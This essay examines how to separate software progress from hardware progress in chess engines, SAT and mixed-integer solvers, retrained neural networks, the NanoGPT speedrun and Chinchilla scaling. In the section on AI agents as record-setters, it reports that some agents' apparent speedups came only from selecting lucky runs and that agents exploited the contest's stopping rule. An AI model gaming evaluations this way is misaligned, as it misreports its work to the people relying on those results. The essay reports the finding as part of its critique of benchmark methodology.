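Chess engines store positions they have already examined to avoid analysing them again. In the slowed-down tests, hippke kept the amount of memory for this constant. Stockfish normally used 128 megabytes, which a computer of the 486 era could have had but rarely did. According to hippke, the amount changes the rating by only a few Elo, but Christiano wanted an experiment that matched the old machine's memory. Stockfish 8 also needs recompiling for such old processors, and a version written for them might run a few times faster.

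All the matches between Stockfish 3 and 13 were played at 30 seconds per game or less, and hippke only assumed that the results would hold for longer games. They may not, because the Stockfish team also does most of its testing with very short games, and its engine may be unusually strong at them.

Hippke's numbers allow a rough version of Christiano's two-way comparison. Rebel was rated 2415 with about three minutes per move on a 90 MHz Pentium. Stockfish 8 needs about 16,000 positions per move for that rating, which would take about two seconds on the same machine, roughly 85 times less than Rebel's time. On modern hardware, Rebel searching 16 million positions per move matched Stockfish 13 searching 20,000, a factor of 800. Stockfish's progress between versions 8 and 13 explains some of the difference between these factors, but Stockfish 8 would also need only about 32,000 positions to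 match Rebel on modern hardware, a factor of 500. Adaptation to larger computers therefore seems to multiply the software gain by about six, although the ratings come from different lists and the result could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

Later tests by other people also show a very large advantage for new software on modern machines. Participants in *The future of computer chess* (2025), a discussion on the forum TalkChess, cite a match between Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, and a version of Stockfish from April 2020. Both ran on 2020 hardware, and Stockfish won easily although Fruit had 1,000 times as long to think. In *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre* (2026), Kovaci gave Houdini 6.03 a hundred times as much thinking time as Stockfish 18 and 16 times as much memory for stored positions, but Stockfish still won by 65.5 to 34.5. Both tests correspond to Christiano's second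 match, so their factors include adaptation.

The TalkChess participants disagreed about what the Fruit result means. Christopher Whittington argued that much of what looks like software progress became possible only with more memory and speed. Ronald de Man replied that the 2020 version would have run perfectly well on a computer from 2005, when he already had two gigabytes of memory. He is right about that version, but developing an engine also takes computing power. Later in *The future of computer chess*, John Kominek pointed out that the team develops Stockfish on what amounts to a supercomputer, mainly for use on desktops, laptops and phones. The team can play enormous numbers of test games to decide whether a small change helps, which nobody could have done in 2005. Kominek concluded that it isn't possible to fully divide the credit between hardware and software.

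Neural networks make it even harder to separate hardware gains from software gains. Since version 12, released in 2020, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small trained neural network. Stockfish 13's 32-fold advantage over Stockfish 3 therefore includes the benefit of training compute, which the experiment counts as software. Christiano had intended to use a version from before Stockfish adopted the network.

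### Whether chess is representative

One commenter on Christiano's post objected that studying chess would teach us little about AI in general. The commenter argued that researchers choose chess because it has a long history and steady progress, which selects for a field without sudden breakthroughs. The commenter also said that chess engines improved through many small tricks specific to chess, whereas in some other fields a single paper has cut the compute required by 20 orders of magnitude, and in others nearly all the progress has come from hardware.

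Christiano accepted that board games attract early work because there is an obvious way to start. But he knew of very few problems where a breakthrough of that size came after people cared about the answer, and he asked for examples. He also described machine learning as "a slow accumulation of little tricks". He thought chess was unusual mainly because its measure of performance has stayed the same, which makes the data cleaner but doesn't make progress itself very different.

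This is a fair defence of chess as one case among several, which is all Christiano wanted. It is a less convincing answer to another commenter, who argued that the strongest game-playing programs now depend on neural networks that nobody could have trained on old hardware. In the 2020 tests, hippke found that the neural-network engine Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach 3000 Elo on a slow processor, and that some networks might not run on old machines at all. Christiano replied that progress in other software is still some evidence about neural networks, and that studying more fields would show how much. He was as interested in factoring large numbers and in logic solvers, for which another commenter had already found an experiment of the same kind, as he was in chess.

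## Logic and optimisation solvers run on old and new machines

A SAT solver takes a logical formula made of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make the formula true or shows that none exist. Engineers use SAT solvers in circuit design, scheduling and software verification. SAT solvers are better suited than chess engines to tests that span decades, because each problem has a definite answer and researchers have kept the same file format since 1993, so a solver from 1996 can read a problem written in 2012.

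### The time-leap experiment

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared three new solvers on an old computer with three old solvers on a new one. The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one was an Intel Xeon server bought in 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. Fichte and colleagues also ran each solver on the computer from its own era, so there are results for all six solvers on both computers.

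| Solver | Year | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| At least one old solver | | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| At least one new solver | | 124 | 198 |

New solvers on the old computer each solved 77 to 106 problems, and old solvers on the new computer each solved 71 to 93. Both groups solved 124 problems in total, counting every problem that at least one solver in the group solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites the experiment to support much the same conclusion.

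The answer depends heavily on the solver, though. Twenty years of hardware progress let Grasp solve only three more problems, while siege solved 56 more. Comparing only siege and MapleSat19 would credit hardware with 56 extra problems and software with 40, while comparing only Grasp and Glucose would credit hardware with three and software with 33. Fichte and colleagues also compared the teams solver by solver and reported a score of 7–1 in favour of the new solvers. There are nine pairings, however, and their table gives 8–1, partly because MapleSat19 beat Grasp by a single problem.

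A third of the gain appears only when both software and hardware change. The old solvers managed 87 problems on the old computer. New software alone adds 37, new hardware alone adds 37, and the two together add 111. Some of the extra gain may reflect how many problems lie at each level of difficulty, but some of it looks like the adaptation to bigger computers that Christiano wanted to measure in chess. On the old computer, MiniSat, a solver from 2008, solved 84 problems and MapleSat19 solved 77. On the new one, MiniSat solved 178 and MapleSat19 solved 195. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it for modern machines.

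Fichte and colleagues had also chosen the teams partly by performance on modern computers, which handicapped the solvers that had to run on the Pentium. The rules also put the new computer at a disadvantage by leaving much of its capacity unused. It had 128 gigabytes of memory, and they excluded solvers that use several processor cores at once. They didn't check the solvers' answers, so a wrong answer would have counted as a solved problem.

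### Lost code and containers

Most of the difficulty was in finding the old material, which Fichte and colleagues compare to "digging through a burnt library". Siege's author had retired and the source code seems to be lost, so they used a surviving compiled copy. A copy of BerkMin, another successful early solver, turned up in someone's backup but depended on system files so old that it wouldn't run on modern Linux. BerkMin's authors didn't reply to a request for the code. The version of Grasp came from a colleague. When Fichte and colleagues compiled old solvers as 64-bit programs, many crashed or solved fewer problems, so they used 32-bit versions.

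Finding suitable problems was also hard. The problems from the 2002 competition were no longer on its website because the organisers had let the domain lapse. A collection from 1992–93 survived, but Glucose solved nearly all of its problems in under a second each. Many recent competition problems were too large for the old computer. Fichte and colleagues used a set that other researchers had sampled from competitions in 2009 and 2012 to cover a range of difficulty. Developers had often tuned their solvers on this set, which probably helped the newer solvers.

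*SAT Heritage* (Audemard, Paulevé and Simon, 2020) describes an archive of solvers meant to prevent such losses. The paper counts 1,058 entries in SAT competitions and earlier collections up to 2019, including some repeats. The archive stores solvers in Docker containers, which package a program with the system files it needs. Where source code survives, the archive compiles it under a version of Linux from the solver's time. Users can run any solver in the archive with a one-line command.

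In 2020, however, most of the archive's build instructions still downloaded files from competition websites. Similar sources for other solvers had already disappeared. Audemard and colleagues were moving the files to Zenodo, a public research archive. Fichte and colleagues advise against depending closely on containers because the container software may become obsolete. They prefer source code, or compiled programs that need few outside files, but they think a shared archive could help if competition organisers adopted it. Audemard and colleagues point out that their build instructions are plain text, so someone could convert them to another system.

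In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues instead adapted the source code of historical solvers to modern compilers. Biere (2023) reports that some of the fixes for 64-bit computers were trivial and others hard to find. Such fixes could change how a solver behaves, but *The SAT Museum POS'23 Artifact* (2023) contains the original code, the fixes and the logs of the runs, so readers can check whether they did. Neither approach preserves old hardware, so repeating the time-leap experiment would still require a working Pentium III.

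### Successive releases on one computer

Linear programming finds the best value of a quantity, such as profit or cost, subject to limits written as linear equations or inequalities. In mixed-integer programming, some variables must be whole numbers, for example because a company can't build half a factory. Companies have sold solvers for both kinds of problem for decades, so a researcher with access to the old releases can time them all on the same hardware.

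*A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports a test of twelve releases of the solver CPLEX. In late 2007, Bixby compiled the releases for a set of identical computers and ran each on 1,892 mixed-integer programming problems from universities and industry. For each pair of consecutive releases, he calculated the geometric mean speedup on the problems that at least one of the two had solved. Multiplying these means gave a total speedup of 29,000 times. The largest step was a tenfold gain in 1998, when CPLEX's developers added techniques that researchers had been publishing for thirty years.

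Public benchmarks then suggested that the first release of Gurobi, a rival solver, performed about as well as the last CPLEX release in the test. Bixby found that later Gurobi releases brought a further 16.2-fold speedup, bringing the total to about 470,000-fold. Hernandez and Brown (2020) plotted these results by date in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* and found that speed had doubled every 13 months for 21 years. They put the hardware gain over the same period at about 1,500-fold.

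Hernandez and Brown also cautioned that Bixby, as chief executive of Gurobi, had an incentive to show progress. This concern applies most directly to the Gurobi figure, since he ran the CPLEX test before Gurobi's first release. They also noted that Bixby stopped each run after 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours, and recorded that time for unsolved problems. Older releases reached the limit more often and so looked faster than they were. Hernandez and Brown therefore considered the estimate conservative.

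But Bixby's way of combining the results could have the opposite effect, as shown by an invented example with two problems and a limit of 1,000 seconds.

| Problem | Release A | Release B | Release C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| Hard | Unsolved | Unsolved | 10 seconds |

Neither A nor B solves the hard problem, so their comparison uses only the easy one, on which B is 100 times faster. The comparison of B with C uses both problems, with speedups of 1 and 100 and a geometric mean of 10. Multiplying the two steps makes C 1,000 times faster than A. Comparing A and C directly, however, gives a speedup of 100 on each problem, with A's failure counted as 1,000 seconds. The two methods would have agreed exactly if the set of problems had stayed the same. The chained result is higher because the first step leaves out the hard problem, which would have shown no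 improvement there.

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a direct comparison by Lodi of CPLEX 1.2, from 1991, and CPLEX 11.0, from 2007, on 1,734 problems. Lodi found a mean speedup of 67.9, while Bixby's chained estimate for the same releases was 29,000. These figures imply doubling times of 32 and 13 months respectively. The two sets of problems weren't identical, so chaining may not explain the whole gap.

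Lodi's figure is probably too low, because the old release solved only 15% of the problems within 30,000 seconds, while the new one solved 67%. For most of the problems that only the new release solved, the true speedup could be much larger than the recorded one. But the two methods differ by a factor of 400, so it isn't safe to call the 13-month doubling time conservative.

Similar figures have spread widely. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, gives a hardware-independent speedup of 780,000-fold from 1991 to 2015. In *The Mathematics of László Lovász*, Grötschel and Nešetřil (2023) reproduce a longer version of Bixby's chart and put the speedup from 1990 to 2019 at 3.5 million times. If the longer series is consistent with the earlier one, solvers became only about seven times faster between 2012 and 2019, a doubling time of well over two years.

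### Solvers from 2001 and 2020

Koch and colleagues compared the fastest solver of about 2001 with the fastest of 2020 on each problem. Their study is more independent than Bixby's because it covers several companies' solvers, though one author worked for Fair Isaac, which sells one of them. Fair Isaac, IBM and MOSEK supplied the old versions. On a modern computer, the new solvers were about nine times faster at linear programming and 50 times faster at mixed-integer programming. By running old software on a Pentium III and on the modern computer, they estimated that hardware had become about 20 times faster. Together, the software and hardware gains are therefore about 180-fold for linear programming and 1,000-fold for mixed-integer programming.

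A 50-fold gain over twenty years means doubling every three and a half years, far slower than Hernandez and Brown's 13 months. But the 50-fold figure covers only problems that both old and new solvers could solve within a day. Even on the modern computer, the old solvers failed on 149 of the 240 problems in a standard collection from 2017. The new solvers solved those 149 in an average of 104 seconds.

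Koch and colleagues show the effect of combining solved and unsolved problems in one score. One common method counts an unsolved problem as taking the full time limit, and others penalise it by counting 10 or 100 times the limit.

| Time limit | Count the limit | Count 10 times the limit | Count 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

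The "speedup" ranges from 37 to 8,125, even though every cell uses the same solvers and problems. Koch and colleagues sensibly report both the speedup on problems that both generations solved and the number of problems that only the new solvers could solve, instead of a single figure.

Their split between software and hardware gains is less clean. The new solvers could use up to eight processor cores, while the old ones mostly used one, and the 20-fold hardware estimate comes from single-core tests. Some of the 50-fold "algorithmic" gain therefore comes from using extra cores. Developers had also tuned their solvers on the standard problem collections, and Koch and colleagues accept that this may overstate progress.

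The hardware estimate also predates recent progress in using GPUs for these solvers. In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that ran on GPUs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes increasingly effective use of GPUs for linear programming, and puts the total speedup in mixed-integer programming since the early 2000s at between a thousandfold and a millionfold. The bottom of that range matches the estimate from Koch and colleagues.

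### Choosing the problems

The choice of problems can change a result as much as the time limit can. In another study that Koch and colleagues cite, CPLEX became 4.7 times faster between 2002 and 2012 on 2,928 problems, but up to 79 times faster on those that had been difficult for the 2002 release. Selecting problems because an old solver was slow on them favours the new solver. Part of the old solver's slowness may be bad luck, since just reordering the lines of a problem can greatly change the running time.

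A similar difficulty arose with SAT solvers in the AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University. The computer scientist Lars Kotthoff took the top, middle and bottom solvers from each annual competition between 2016 and 2020. He ran all 15 on the 400 problems from the 2020 competition, using the same hardware and a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem. The best solvers barely improved from 2016 to 2018 but improved substantially in both 2019 and 2020. The middle-ranked solver of 2019 beat every earlier winner.

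However, only the 2020 solvers had competed on these problems, and Biere notes that entrants in recent competitions also contribute problems of their own. This could have given the 2020 solvers an advantage. Two charts from the SAT Museum, which appear to rank past winners by performance, offer a partial check. In Biere's chart for problems from 2022, the 2020 winner ranks above the 2019 winner. In *SAT Competition All Time Winners on SAT Competition 2002 Benchmarks*, the 2019 winner comes first and the 2020 winner fourth. Both charts rank the 2019 winner above those of 2016 to 2018. The 2019 improvement therefore holds on problems written twenty years apart, but the further gain in 2020 depends on which problems are used.

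## Old neural networks trained again

Researchers can test an old solver or chess engine as soon as they get it to run, but they have to train an old neural network again, which requires the training data and procedure as well as the program. They usually take an old result as the target and measure the resources needed to reach it with newer machines or methods.

### A digit recogniser from 1989

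In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained a small network to read handwritten digits from US postal codes. It had about 9,760 parameters, and training took three days on a Sun workstation. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. His laptop trained it in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster. A data-centre GPU was slower than the laptop, probably because the network is tiny and learns from one image at a time.

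| | Errors on 7,291 training images | Errors on 2,007 test images | Test error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1989 | 10 | 102 | 5.0% |
| Rerun, 2022 | 45 | 82 | 4.1% |

Karpathy had to guess several details. LeCun and colleagues had connected two of the layers by "a scheme that will not be discussed here", and the formula for the starting weights seemed to be missing decimal points and perhaps a square-root sign in the surviving PDF. He also replaced their variant of Newton's method with a simpler training procedure.

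The data were a bigger problem because Karpathy believed the original images were lost. He took the same number of images from MNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits, and shrank them to 16 pixels square. The rerun did worse than the original on its training images but better on its test images, which suggests the original test set was harder. According to *MNIST database*, the original postal images included ambiguous, unclassifiable and mislabelled digits. But chance could shift each test result by about ten errors, so the difference of 20 errors isn't strong evidence. Another rebuild, *LeCun 1989 CNN*, had a test error rate of 4.19%, but it also used MNIST, so it can't show whether the substitution mattered.

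The original images may still exist. A postal dataset available to download has exactly 7,291 training and 2,007 test images, also 16 pixels square. Rerunning the experiment on it would remove the largest doubt about the comparison.

Karpathy then modernised the network step by step.

| Cumulative change | Test errors |
|---|---|
| 1989 design | 82 |
| Modern output layer and loss | 87 |
| Newer optimiser (AdamW) | 72 |
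| Randomly shifted images, 60 passes instead of 23 | 43 |
| Dropout and a simpler activation function, 80 passes | 32 |
| 50,000 training images | 24 |

The version with 32 errors made about 60% fewer mistakes than the plain rerun, but it needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken nearly 12 days on the 1989 workstation. Training the old design for longer hadn't helped much, so the newer methods made the extra compute useful. Karpathy also tried a miniature transformer with roughly the same number of parameters and operations, but it couldn't match the old network. As with chess engines, some newer designs have an advantage only on bigger computers.

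### AlexNet's accuracy as a fixed target

Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute newer networks need to match AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their target was 79.1% "top-5" accuracy, meaning the right label was among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. For most networks they used PyTorch's example code and suggested settings. They calculated compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of epochs needed to reach the target. These are six of their 16 networks.

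| Network | Year | Epochs | Billion operations per image | Compute saving over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 2014 | 12 | 7.98 | 0.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 8 | 3.86 | 2.2 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

The headline result is that the compute needed fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. This figure tracks only the most efficient network at each date, which is a reasonable way to measure what was possible but overstates the saving from a typical new design. The median saving among the 15 newer networks was 3.6-fold, and two of them needed more compute than AlexNet.

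Several other choices affect the measured gain. AlexNet's compute total covers all 90 training epochs, although it had reached 78.8% after 62. Counting only those 62 would have cut the gain to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also gave every network except AlexNet a smoother learning-rate schedule (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights). Before that change, many networks reached the target at exactly epoch 31, when the old schedule first cut the rate. The smoother schedule often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold, with no meaningful effect on final accuracy.

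The last step, from 25-fold to 44-fold, depends on EfficientNet needing four epochs, a figure its developers supplied privately. If it had needed five, the gain would have been 36-fold.

The published table also has the wrong unit. It gives AlexNet's compute as 266.1 teraflop/s-days, but the printed inputs, tripled to include the backward pass, come to 2.66 × 10^17 operations, or 3.1 teraflop/s-days. The labeled figure is therefore 86 times too high. The inputs also appear to count a multiplication and an addition as one operation. Counting them separately gives 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP, close to OpenAI's two estimates for AlexNet. Neither problem affects the 44-fold ratio, because both apply equally to every row.

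Hernandez and Brown tested a harder target, the accuracy of ResNet-50, and found that the training compute needed to reach it fell tenfold in four years. They give the halving time as 17 months, although a tenfold fall in four years implies 14. Both figures are close to the AlexNet result.

For translation, they estimated a much larger gain, 61-fold in three years, without retraining any networks. They took the compute for the older system, Seq2Seq, from OpenAI's compute article, which lists 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP, but the calculations in that article's appendix give only about 8 × 10^18. The larger figure probably counts all five networks that Seq2Seq's developers combined for their best score. Counting only one would reduce the gain to about twelvefold.

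### Whether a rebuilt network counts

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, studied the same field without retraining any networks. They extended an existing list of 124 image-recognition models, using results from the original publications, and fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on "effective" compute and data. On a logarithmic scale, effective compute is

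C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

where compute is relative to AlexNet's. One year of progress therefore adds as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or 2.8. At that rate the compute needed halves every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu report nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months that includes Hernandez and Brown's 16.

The researchers left rebuilt versions of old networks out of their dataset because they considered the reported accuracy unreliable and thought that newer libraries and compilers might improve an old design without anyone noticing.

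The second objection applies mainly to studies that measure training time or cost, or that estimate compute from chip-hours. A faster library shortens a run without changing the number of operations, so it does not affect Hernandez and Brown's count. Software that changes what a network learns is a problem for studies that count operations as well. Hernandez and Brown believed that their version of AlexNet started from better initial weights than the original. If that made the old network more efficient, their study understates progress.

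The 2010s rebuild of AlexNet scored 79.1%, while the original paper reported 83.0%. Different test procedures may explain some of the gap, but the "AlexNet-level" target is the rebuild's score, which is easier to reach than the published one.

Using only original publications also has drawbacks, because developers tuned those networks for final accuracy and few reported how much compute they had used. Nobody had trained the old designs to modern accuracy either, so the formula has to predict what that would take. Erdil and Besiroglu also excluded networks designed by automated search, which would remove EfficientNet, the end point of the 44-fold trend. Their criticism of fixed targets is more damaging. They calculate that the pace Hernandez and Brown measured could vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one, because an old design may need enormous amounts of compute to reach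 a hard target, if it can reach it at all.

### Retraining GPT-2

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, is now a common target for people training language models. Karpathy's open-source project nanochat has a leaderboard for matching the largest version, which had about 1.5 billion parameters. The score to match is 0.256525 on CORE, which combines 22 tests. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the original run used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week at $8 an hour each.

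| Run | Hardware | Hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 32 TPU v3 | 168 | $43,000 |
| nanochat at release, October 2025 | 8 H100 | 12 | $290 |
| 29 January 2026 | 8 H100 | 3.04 | $73 |
| 5 February 2026 | 8 H100 | 2.76 | $66 |
| 14 March 2026 | 8 H100 | 1.65 | $40 |

The nanochat costs are based on a price of $24 an hour for eight H100s, which Willison gives in his account of the release. RepoPilot, a site that summarises code repositories, lists the March result. Willison (2026) also quotes Karpathy's summary of the January run as a 600-fold fall in cost over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

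In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy attributes that fall to better hardware, software, algorithms and training text. The hardware's share is uncertain because it depends on what $8 an hour paid for. In 2019, that was Google's list price for a board of four TPU v3 chips, so the leaderboard's "32 chips" probably means 32 boards. The total cost is the same either way. If $8 paid for one chip, a dollar buys about 21 times as much peak speed on an H100 as it did on a TPU v3, and the other improvements account for a factor of about 28. If it paid for a board, the hardware gain was about fivefold and the other improvements account for a factor of about 110.

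Other estimates vary just as widely. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, cites one analysis that found a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware since 2019 and another that found a 75-fold fall in cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post sceptical of fast exponential trends, estimates a gain of perhaps tenfold from improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, not counting the transformer itself. This estimate excludes much of what made nanochat cheaper, such as better training text and faster code.

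### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, which the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024, entrants train a model with 124 million parameters on eight H100s until its loss on held-out web text falls to 3.28. METR counted 77 records from 36 contributors by March 2026. The contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

Most of the 31-fold gain in under two years came from catching up with earlier research. The 45-minute baseline followed GPT-2's design fairly closely, and METR found that the first 20 records mostly applied existing research. Over the whole contest, imported ideas produced a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas 3.0-fold and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6-fold. Spread over the seven years since GPT-2, the gain is about 1.6-fold a year. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the same annual rate for algorithmic progress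 at a fixed model size and amount of data.

The total gain depends on the choice of baseline. The speedrun's baseline took 90 minutes on eight A100s, while *nanoGPT*, Karpathy's earlier code for training the small GPT-2, took about four days on the same number. Starting from *nanoGPT* would have made the total gain about 64 times larger, though much of the difference comes from its longer training run on different text.

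Speedrun records measure time, so they also include engineering gains that an operation count would miss. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025 with rough estimates of their effects. Changes to the model or its training saved 19 seconds, and engineering changes such as faster data loading saved 9. Over the full history, Gundlach found that training FLOP fell about as fast as training time, which means engineering accounted for a smaller share of the speedup. But he had AI coding tools estimate the FLOP for each record, so those figures need checking too.

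### What a valid entry must supply

NanoGPT entrants submit their complete training code and run logs. The code repository, *modded-nanogpt*, offers a container that fixes the versions of the main GPU software, since a different version could change the timing. Entrants may redesign the model and its training but not change the data. Each new record is a public change to the previous code, so anyone can see what the entrant altered and run both versions on the same machine.

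Entrants must submit logs from enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the average loss meets the target. Two runs of the same program end with slightly different losses because the starting weights and some of the arithmetic vary, so an entrant could otherwise try many random seeds and submit the luckiest run. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.002 across ten runs, for example, the average must be at least about 0.0018 below the target of 3.28. Entries that only make the same calculations run faster are exempt. A similar contest that OpenAI runs for very small models uses the same significance level and also requires a minimum improvement over the previous record.

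On the nanochat leaderboard, entrants report training time, excluding evaluation, and must beat GPT-2's CORE score. They are also asked to report validation loss because CORE can be noisy. For example, among the early records, the 5 February entry had a higher CORE score than the 2 February entry (0.2602 against 0.2578) but a worse validation loss. Unlike the NanoGPT speedrun, nanochat allows new training data, and one of its records came from switching to a different dataset.

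MLPerf Training, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, keeps the program nearly fixed and lets the hardware change, so it is better than the speedruns for tracking computer systems but worse for tracking methods. In its closed division, entrants train a reference model to a set quality and may adjust only certain settings. They repeat the run several times, drop the fastest and slowest times, and average the rest. They publish their code and logs, which other entrants review. MLPerf doesn't provide one continuous series because MLCommons retires old tasks. In 2025, for example, it replaced GPT-3 with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

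### Tuning to a single target

Repeating a run with different random seeds helps rule out lucky results, but it doesn't show whether a method works for other models, datasets or targets. After hundreds of attempts to reach the same loss, contributors will have found settings that suit a model with 124 million parameters and a run of under two minutes. Some of those settings may be useless or harmful in a larger model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that efficiency gains can depend on scale, so a gain measured on a small model may not hold for a larger one.

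Some speedrun ideas carry over to large models. Jordan's contest produced Muon, an optimiser that developers later used in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But a record-setting program usually combines dozens of changes, and the total speedup doesn't show which of them would help at another scale. The nanochat rules address this by requiring that an improvement work for models of different depths. A researcher could apply the same test to old records by training models of several sizes with both the baseline and the record program and checking whether the speedup holds.

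### AI agents as record-setters

By April 2026, the speedrun's history listed four records by AI agents, each shared with a human. METR rated the ideas behind all four as shallow to moderate, much like those in recent human entries. One agent noticed that the compiled code was silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

In a later experiment, METR (2026) had agents try to improve on the March record of 85.56 seconds. When METR reran their final programs, the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, because those agents had only selected lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' changes.

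METR also compared the costs of people and agents. From interviews with two leading contributors, it estimated that a 1% speedup takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,400. It then estimated the budget above which a person would achieve a larger speedup than an agent. Even for the best agents, this was at most about $3,000. The figure depends heavily on the two contributors' recollections, but METR expects the ranking of the models to be more reliable.

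Agents have done more on another track of the speedrun, which fixes the model and data and counts training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs by two agents over two weeks in spring. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. The agents combined and tuned published methods well but made no progress when Prime Intellect required original ideas. The company published the logs, scripts and agents' notes, so outsiders can examine the failed attempts, which most record histories leave out.

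By August the human record had fallen to 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect then tested 18 models from a baseline of 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human record, while Opus 4.8 closed 39%. Models therefore differ greatly in their ability at this task, and METR's cost comparison may already be out of date.

A history of training compute can't use step counts directly, because an optimiser that does more arithmetic in each step could set a record while using more compute in total. The agents also exploited the stopping rule. In their best programs, each run ended when the model reached the target, before the learning-rate schedule had finished.

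An AI agent that starts from an old record may have seen later ones in its training data or online. If it quickly repeats two years of progress, it may be recalling those records rather than finding the improvements itself. Starting from the newest record reduces this risk, but that record may already include other agents' work.

### Models with complete training records

A few developers publish enough for outsiders to check a language model's whole training history. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released the Pythia models in 2023 with their training code, the exact order of the training data, and 154 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for each model. The Allen Institute for AI publishes data, code, checkpoints and logs for its OLMo models. Because the numbers of parameters and training tokens are public, outsiders can recalculate training compute without guessing the number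 of chips or their utilisation.

Checkpoints also make partial reruns possible. Pythia's largest model has about 12 billion parameters and trained for 143,000 steps of roughly two million tokens, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Repeating one interval between checkpoints takes about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1% of the full run. At 40% utilisation that is around 106 H100-hours, or roughly $200 at the price Salunkhe and colleagues used. An outsider could pick an interval at random, rerun it and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The weights wouldn't match exactly, because the order of arithmetic varies between machines, but the loss should be very close. The developer has to release the optimiser's internal state as well as the weights for the restart to be accurate.

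## The Chinchilla scaling law recovered from a published figure

Few developers release anything like Pythia's checkpoints, and many don't even publish the results of the small training runs behind their scaling laws. Outsiders can sometimes recover those results from a chart. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) did this for one of the most influential scaling laws for language models and found that its published coefficients were wrong.

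### What the formula describes

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training data. They trained over 400 language models at DeepMind and fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss L from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

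L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents determine how quickly these two terms shrink. If α is 0.34, doubling the parameters cuts the second term by 21%, and if β is 0.28, doubling the tokens cuts the third by 18%.

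Training compute is about 6ND, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. At the best split, adding 1% more parameters would lower the loss by the same amount as adding 1% more tokens, so αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. The best number of parameters is then proportional to compute raised to the power a, where a = β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate.

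Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. In Approach 1 they trained models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of data. In Approach 2 they fixed several compute budgets and looked for the best model size at each. In Approach 3 they fitted the formula to their results. They concluded that the large models of the time had too many parameters for the data they were trained on. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It outperformed larger models.

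The formula has more uses than the other two approaches because it predicts the loss for any combination of parameters and tokens. Developers can use it to decide how many tokens to use to train a small model that will be cheap to run, and researchers have adapted it to measure algorithmic progress.

### Reading training runs off a chart

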